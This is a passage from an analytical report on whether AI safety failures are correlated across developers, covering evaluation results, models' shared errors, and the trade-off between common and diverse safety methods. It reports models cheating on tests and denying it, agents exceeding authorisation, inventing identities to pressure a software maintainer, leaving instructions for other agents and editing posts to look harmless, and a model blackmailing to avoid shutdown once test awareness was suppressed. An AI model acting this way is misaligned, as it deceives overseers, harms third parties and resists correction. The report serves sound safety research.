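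Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared newer models on 181 scenarios, using judges from three developers. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were about tied for the best results. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary because they depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out a given behaviour. For example, adding more scenarios that tempt models to lie would raise every model's score for lying.

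### Why similar rates do not show joint failure

Two models can misbehave equally often without misbehaving in the same situations. Suppose each misbehaves in 20 of 100 scenarios.

| Scenarios where both misbehave | Scenarios where at least one does | Correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 |

A report that gave only the two rates would be the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need joint data, meaning each model's result on every scenario.

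*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including deception, manipulation and resistance to shutdown. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90.0% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed 87.1%, so they failed about 90 and 117 respectively. Given these totals, the number of scenarios that both models failed could be anywhere from 0 to 90. If their failures were independent, it would be about 12. The scores for each scenario would give the actual number, for this pair and for larger groups of models.

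Petrova and Burden found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and that a single factor explained 60.2% of the variation. This correlation is between behaviours, not between developers, and it would be just as strong if the best models failed on entirely different scenarios. They add that it may arise because developers apply similar training to all the behaviours at once.

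Petrova and Burden did find one weakness that many models shared. Of the 24 models, 14, including the top three, scored lowest on resistance to deliberate attacks, such as prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Shared training could explain this, but so could the difficulty of resisting such attacks.

OpenAI's exchange with Anthropic included a test that came closer to comparing failures item by item. Seven models had to act as maths tutors without giving away the answers, while a user tried to get the answers out of them. Some prompts made at least five of the seven fail. The most effective prompt, a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching, made six fail.

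The two best models, however, failed in different ways. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority and sympathy but tended to accept claims that the rules had changed during the conversation. OpenAI's o3 resisted those claims but failed more often on appeals to authority and sympathy. Littlewood and Miller's model of separately written software allows for this pattern, in which the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another. OpenAI did not report how often both models failed on the same prompt, so their failures could still be positively correlated.

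Even complete joint data on scenarios would not settle whether AI projects are independent, because it would only show whether two existing models misbehave in the same situations. Cumulative risk depends on whether one developer is more likely to produce a dangerous model when another has done so, and each generation of models provides only one observation per developer. In the sabotage scenario, one developer in six had a model that often sabotaged covertly, which rules out perfect correlation for this behaviour but fits independence and many degrees of partial correlation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to run the same scenarios on many generations of models. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any developer.

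### Shared training, the test or the developer

The best evidence for a weakness shared by many models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have demonstrated it in four families of open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral.

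However, researchers caused the failure on purpose in these experiments. In the engineers' terms, the shared weakness is a coupling factor, and the bad training data is the root cause. Several developers would fail together only if the same kind of bad data reached all of them, which is possible because their training data overlaps. If each made its own mistake with its data, their failures could still be independent.

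Cheating on tasks is harder to interpret. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and that most would not admit it when asked. One possible cause is that developers reward models in training for passing tests, which can also reward cheating. Another is that the tasks made cheating unusually easy.

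In a second test, the AI safety company Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios in which an agent could game the scoring or cross a boundary instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the test alone can't explain a gap of nearly 80 to one. The gap also suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of methods that all developers share.

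A behaviour that is common because of the test can still be harmful. An unrealistic test that makes every model misbehave is weak evidence about real use. But a realistic test may have exposed a situation that most models handle badly, such as the circle problem, where many of the coding agents went wrong. Models from several developers could then fail together whenever that situation arose.

### Agents that left instructions for other agents

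Attempts can also become dependent once trained models are in use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 with seven models and 122 runs. The testers gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Number of such actions |
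|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The test itself was part of the reason these figures seem to point to one developer. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards breaking rules, but adds that some agents did so even with correct instructions.

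The nine runs with Mythos 5 were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. One attempt therefore raised the risk of another. This did not depend on shared training, so agents from different developers could leave and find messages in the same way.

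AISI says the agents acted to complete their assigned task. That fits what *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) calls overeagerness, meaning reckless action in pursuit of the user's goal. Scheming instead serves a goal the user does not share. An overeager agent can still do serious damage, but it is easier to catch if it is not trying to hide. The distinction is less clear in this case because, when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

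### What tests of present models can tell about later ones

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models but sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. AISI's incident happened the next month. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, a change it had already discussed in its August risk report. The favourable comparison with other models was therefore a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave with open internet access and a very hard task.

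More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI lab. AISI reported no sabotage by the Claude models but warned that sophisticated models might attempt it only when confident of success.

Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which awareness of a test probably hid bad behaviour. In an earlier scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, it resorted to blackmail about 7% of the time. If models from every developer learn to recognise tests, all of them could pass for the same reason, and ten clean results would be little stronger evidence of safety than one. Anthropic made its Petri scenarios more realistic,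 which cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that such cheating is a sign of trouble where the stakes are higher. Petrova and Burden's single factor gives this some support, because models that did badly on one behaviour tended to do badly on others, except for self-preservation. A model's general score did not predict how it would behave when it faced shutdown or replacement, and if anything the relation ran slightly the other way. Good results on ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence about resistance to shutdown, which is one of the behaviours that matter most for a loss of human control.

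Petrova and Burden also found that more capable models tended to have higher alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.72. This could mean that developers are getting better at alignment as their models improve, or that more capable models are better at working out what a test measures. If the second explanation is right, scores could rise at every developer while the risk stayed the same.

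## Sharing safety methods or keeping developers different

If five AI developers adopt the same good safety method, each becomes safer, but all five share any flaw in the method. If each develops its own method, they are less likely to share a flaw, but five methods could fail instead of one. Companies and regulators face this trade-off whenever they agree on common tests or decide whether to publish alignment research.

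### Five methods or one

Suppose five developers each use a different safety method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of failing. Alternatively, all five share one method, which fails for all of them with probability s and otherwise works for all of them. With the shared method, the probability of a catastrophe is s, whether a catastrophe takes one failure or five.

With separate methods, the chance that at least one fails is 41.0%, as in the earlier example of five attempts at 10%. Under the any-failure condition, sharing is therefore safer whenever s is below 41.0%. Even a shared method four times as likely to fail as each developer's own, at 40%, would be slightly safer.

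Under the all-failure condition, separate methods lead to a catastrophe only 0.001% of the time, so sharing is safer only if s is below that. By the rule of three, showing that a method is this reliable would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody could run that many on very capable systems.

If two failures are enough for a catastrophe, the limit on s is 8.1%. A shared method that is as good as the separate ones (s = 10%) is therefore safer only when one failure is enough.

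Under the any-failure condition, sharing one method lowers the cumulative risk even if developers don't pick the best one. Suppose one of the five methods has a 2% risk and the other four have 12% each, so that the average is still 10%. If each developer uses a different method, the cumulative risk is 41.2%. If they all adopt the best method, it is 2%, and if they all adopt one of the worse ones by mistake, it is 12%.

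### What the thresholds leave out

When a shared method fails, it fails for every developer, and none is left unaffected to respond. If developers use separate methods and at least one fails, the average number of failures is 1.2, so usually four developers still have aligned systems that could help people find the dangerous system, defend against it or shut it down.

If the unaffected developers have a fixed probability of containing a failure, however many methods have failed, the risk with separate methods falls. The highest s at which sharing methods is safer also falls.

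| Chance that unaffected developers contain a failure | Sharing is safer if s is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.41% |
| 100% | 0.001% |

The first row is the any-failure condition and the last is the all-failure condition. If s is 10%, sharing is safer unless the unaffected developers would contain at least three-quarters of failures. If s is 2%, they would have to contain 95%. Whether developers should share methods therefore depends partly on whether aligned AIs could stop a misaligned one that is six months ahead, which Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about.

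A shared failure may also be harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents fail together, the result can look like genuine agreement. Five developers using the same safety method might likewise all miss a problem and treat one another's clean results as confirmation.

The calculation also assumes that the separate methods fail independently, which the evidence on models' shared errors makes doubtful. If half of each developer's 10% risk came from a cause that would make all five fail, the limits on s would be 26.5% under the any-failure condition and 5% under the all-failure condition. The second limit is 5,000 times its earlier value, because developers who already share a serious weakness have much less diversity to lose.

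Developers can still make mistakes when applying a shared method. If each has a separate 2% chance of applying it wrongly, the any-failure limit on s falls from 41.0% to 34.7%.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

How much protection a developer gets from combining several safety techniques depends on whether they fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

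- The technique costs so much, often in performance, that developers won't use it. Dung and Mai call this cost a safety tax.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities jump suddenly.
- Models begin to pretend to be aligned early in their training.
- AI systems collude to defeat the checks on them.
- Narrow training on bad examples produces emergent misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
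- Models apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table gives the number of these failure modes that Dung and Mai's summary table assigns to each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
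| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates the answers using rules that people wrote | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
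| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 | 0 |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training are RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. All three share five of the seven failure modes: capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, work that is hard to judge, and dangerous generalisation. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three techniques alone carries a high risk.

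Debate and representation engineering share far fewer failure modes. In the summary table, only dangerous generalisation clearly applies to both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although they know of no highly capable general system that developers have trained through debate.

They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It is theoretical, covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and leaves out monitoring and safety tests. Some of their judgements also differ between the table and the text. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would give it four failure modes instead of two. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result for the three cheap techniques.

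Safety techniques can share a failure mode without their failures being perfectly correlated. Suppose three techniques can fail only if models learn to deceive early, which has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, each technique has an independent 50% chance of failing. Overall, each technique has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 2.5%, compared with 0.1% if their failures were completely independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated.

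Dung and Mai infer that adding a fairly unreliable technique can reduce risk more than adding a reliable one, if the unreliable one fails under different conditions from the technique already in use. Suppose a developer's current technique fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5% risk, while adding an independent one that fails 40% of the time leaves a 4% risk.

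### From one system to several developers

Dung and Mai study the protections around a single system and conclude that correlation makes AI risk much higher. This conclusion does not carry over to correlation between developers, which lowers the risk if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Their list still helps show which failures would affect several developers together. Some of the conditions are probably facts about AI in general. For example, if judging work is about as hard as doing it, RLHF would become unreliable at every developer that uses it. Other conditions can be local, such as one company training a model on bad data or refusing to pay for an expensive method.

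If five developers use the three techniques in the example above, and early deception appears either at all of them or at none, the chance that at least one developer's protections all fail is 9.7%. If deception instead arises separately at each developer, with the same 20% probability, the chance is 11.9%. The chance that all five developers' protections fail is tiny in both cases, but about 600 times higher in the first.

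A safety technique protects only the developers that use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop methods such as Scientist AI, because these projects face less competitive pressure. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, such a project would reduce the danger mainly by producing a method that others adopt, or an AI that helps defend everyone.

### The case for common standards and open safety research

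Common standards make the most sense when the least careful developer accounts for most of the risk. Suppose four developers share a method that has a 2% risk of failing for all of them at once, and a fifth uses its own method with a 20% risk. The cumulative risk is 21.6%. If the fifth adopts the shared method, the cumulative risk falls to 2%. Open research helps most where a company has few safety researchers of its own.

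When all developers use the same method, researchers everywhere can also look for its flaws, and one repair protects every developer. Because most leading language models are transformers, a technique for examining one model's internal workings often helps with the others. If developers used several unrelated designs, researchers would have to study each separately. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and correct if every firm uses the same algorithm.

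On this view, a developer with an unusual approach adds to the total risk even if it is as careful as the rest. If five developers share a method with a 5% risk, a sixth that adopts it adds no risk, but a sixth that uses its own method, also with a 5% risk, raises the total to 9.75%.

Publishing a safety method can backfire if the method also makes products better. RLHF makes models less likely to misbehave, but it also makes them much more useful, so publishing a method like it may help more companies build very capable systems. That would increase n, the number of attempts. Publishing warnings about dangers, or tests for them, carries less of this risk.

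### What companies and regulators share

AI companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed a voluntary agreement to do so in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is among them.

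The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and have used the agreement to develop test data for biological and cyber risks. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but gives no measurements of them.

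Sharing warnings about flaws largely avoids the trade-off. In the earlier example of five developers, half of each developer's 10% risk comes from one common cause. If a warning lets all of them remove that cause, the chance that at least one fails falls from 26.5% to 22.6%, and the chance that all five fail falls from 5% to less than one in a million. Sharing test data is less clearly beneficial, because every company that relies on the data could miss the same danger.

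The Forum also publishes common guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists four technical reports from April to August 2025, on testing capabilities, setting risk thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors, and a fifth, from February 2026, on cyber risks. Such guidance can raise the standard at weaker companies without making every company train models the same way.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a stronger body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. The companies planned for it to set standards for testing AI models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards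 Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, and had not set out its enforcement powers.

A standard does little to reduce cumulative risk if it doesn't cover the most dangerous developer. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or most developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He disputed who should write the guardrails, not the need for them. If smaller companies see the standards as a way to shut them out, they have less reason to adopt them.

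SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not prescribe one safety method. Developers can therefore take different approaches, and outsiders can compare them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

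### The case for deliberate diversity

Researchers who study algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, often start by comparing it to farming. Farmers who plant a single crop risk losing the whole harvest to one disease.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. If two firms hire one after the other from the same applicants using the same ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up, and a single mistake can affect both hires. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it may spot a strong applicant that the first missed. Together, the firms can hire worse people with a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method either would use alone. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, which can leave both worse off.

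In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues raised the related worry that the same people would be turned away everywhere. They found that systems sharing training data did concentrate bad outcomes on the same individuals. Results for systems sharing a base model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms choose. An applicant whom every algorithm ranks second can still get no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds, for one model of a hiring market, that monoculture does not seem to be a serious threat to overall welfare.

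The warnings and the reassurance don't carry over directly to AI catastrophe. Hiring has a fixed number of jobs, so one applicant's loss is another's gain, but any number of AI developers could fail. Hedden and Raghavan accept two arguments for diversity that still apply to safety research. Different algorithms bring in more information than one, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar choices over uncertain ones that might turn out better.

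Suppose alignment is hard and each of five very different methods has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67.2%, compared with 20% if everyone pursues the same method. Everyone benefits only if researchers can tell which method works and other developers adopt it before they build dangerous systems. If five developers deploy such systems, each relying on a different one of these methods, the chance that every method works is 0.032%.

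The case for diversity is therefore strongest during research, when a failed method only wastes time, and weakest at deployment if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely, but only if someone had already developed it.

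### Different protections inside each developer, the best ones shared

A developer can combine protections that fail for different reasons and share the best of them with its competitors. Doing both gave the lowest cumulative risk in the earlier example of five developers with three protections each. But all five developers fail together if they have the same protections. Giving each developer a different extra protection reduces this danger.

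Suppose again that each protection fails 40% of the time, independently of the others, and that a shared protection fails at all five developers or at none.

| Protections at each developer | At least one developer fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three of its own | 28.2% | 0.0001% |
| Three shared | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Two shared and one of its own | 14.8% | 0.16% |
| Three shared and one of its own | 5.9% | 0.07% |

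Replacing a shared protection with a separate one more than doubles the chance that at least one developer fails. Adding a separate protection to the three shared ones cuts the chance that all five developers fail to about a hundredth of what it was, and slightly lowers the chance that at least one fails. A developer with the resources for a fourth protection should therefore keep the three shared ones and add one that its competitors don't use.

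Protections that fail in different ways are hard to find. The three cheap techniques in Dung and Mai's analysis share most of their failure modes, so combining them gives a developer much less protection than three independent techniques would. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are easy to combine in current training, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI would need a new way of training. More independent protections are therefore likely to cost more.

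Protections built on the same model are also likely to have the same weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI model writes, defends and tests. If the model has a blind spot, it can introduce a flaw, fail to defend against it and fail to test for it. Using different models helps, but in the evidence the paper reviews, their failures are still far from independent, let alone negatively correlated, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows for.

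A monitor bought from another company may still miss the same cases as a developer's own protections, since models from different companies often make the same errors. Tieman and Markou recommend measuring how similarly the models in a system behave and checking that measure against the failures that matter. A developer could do this by planting known kinds of bad behaviour and recording which protections miss the same cases. The results would cover only the failures the testers thought to plant.
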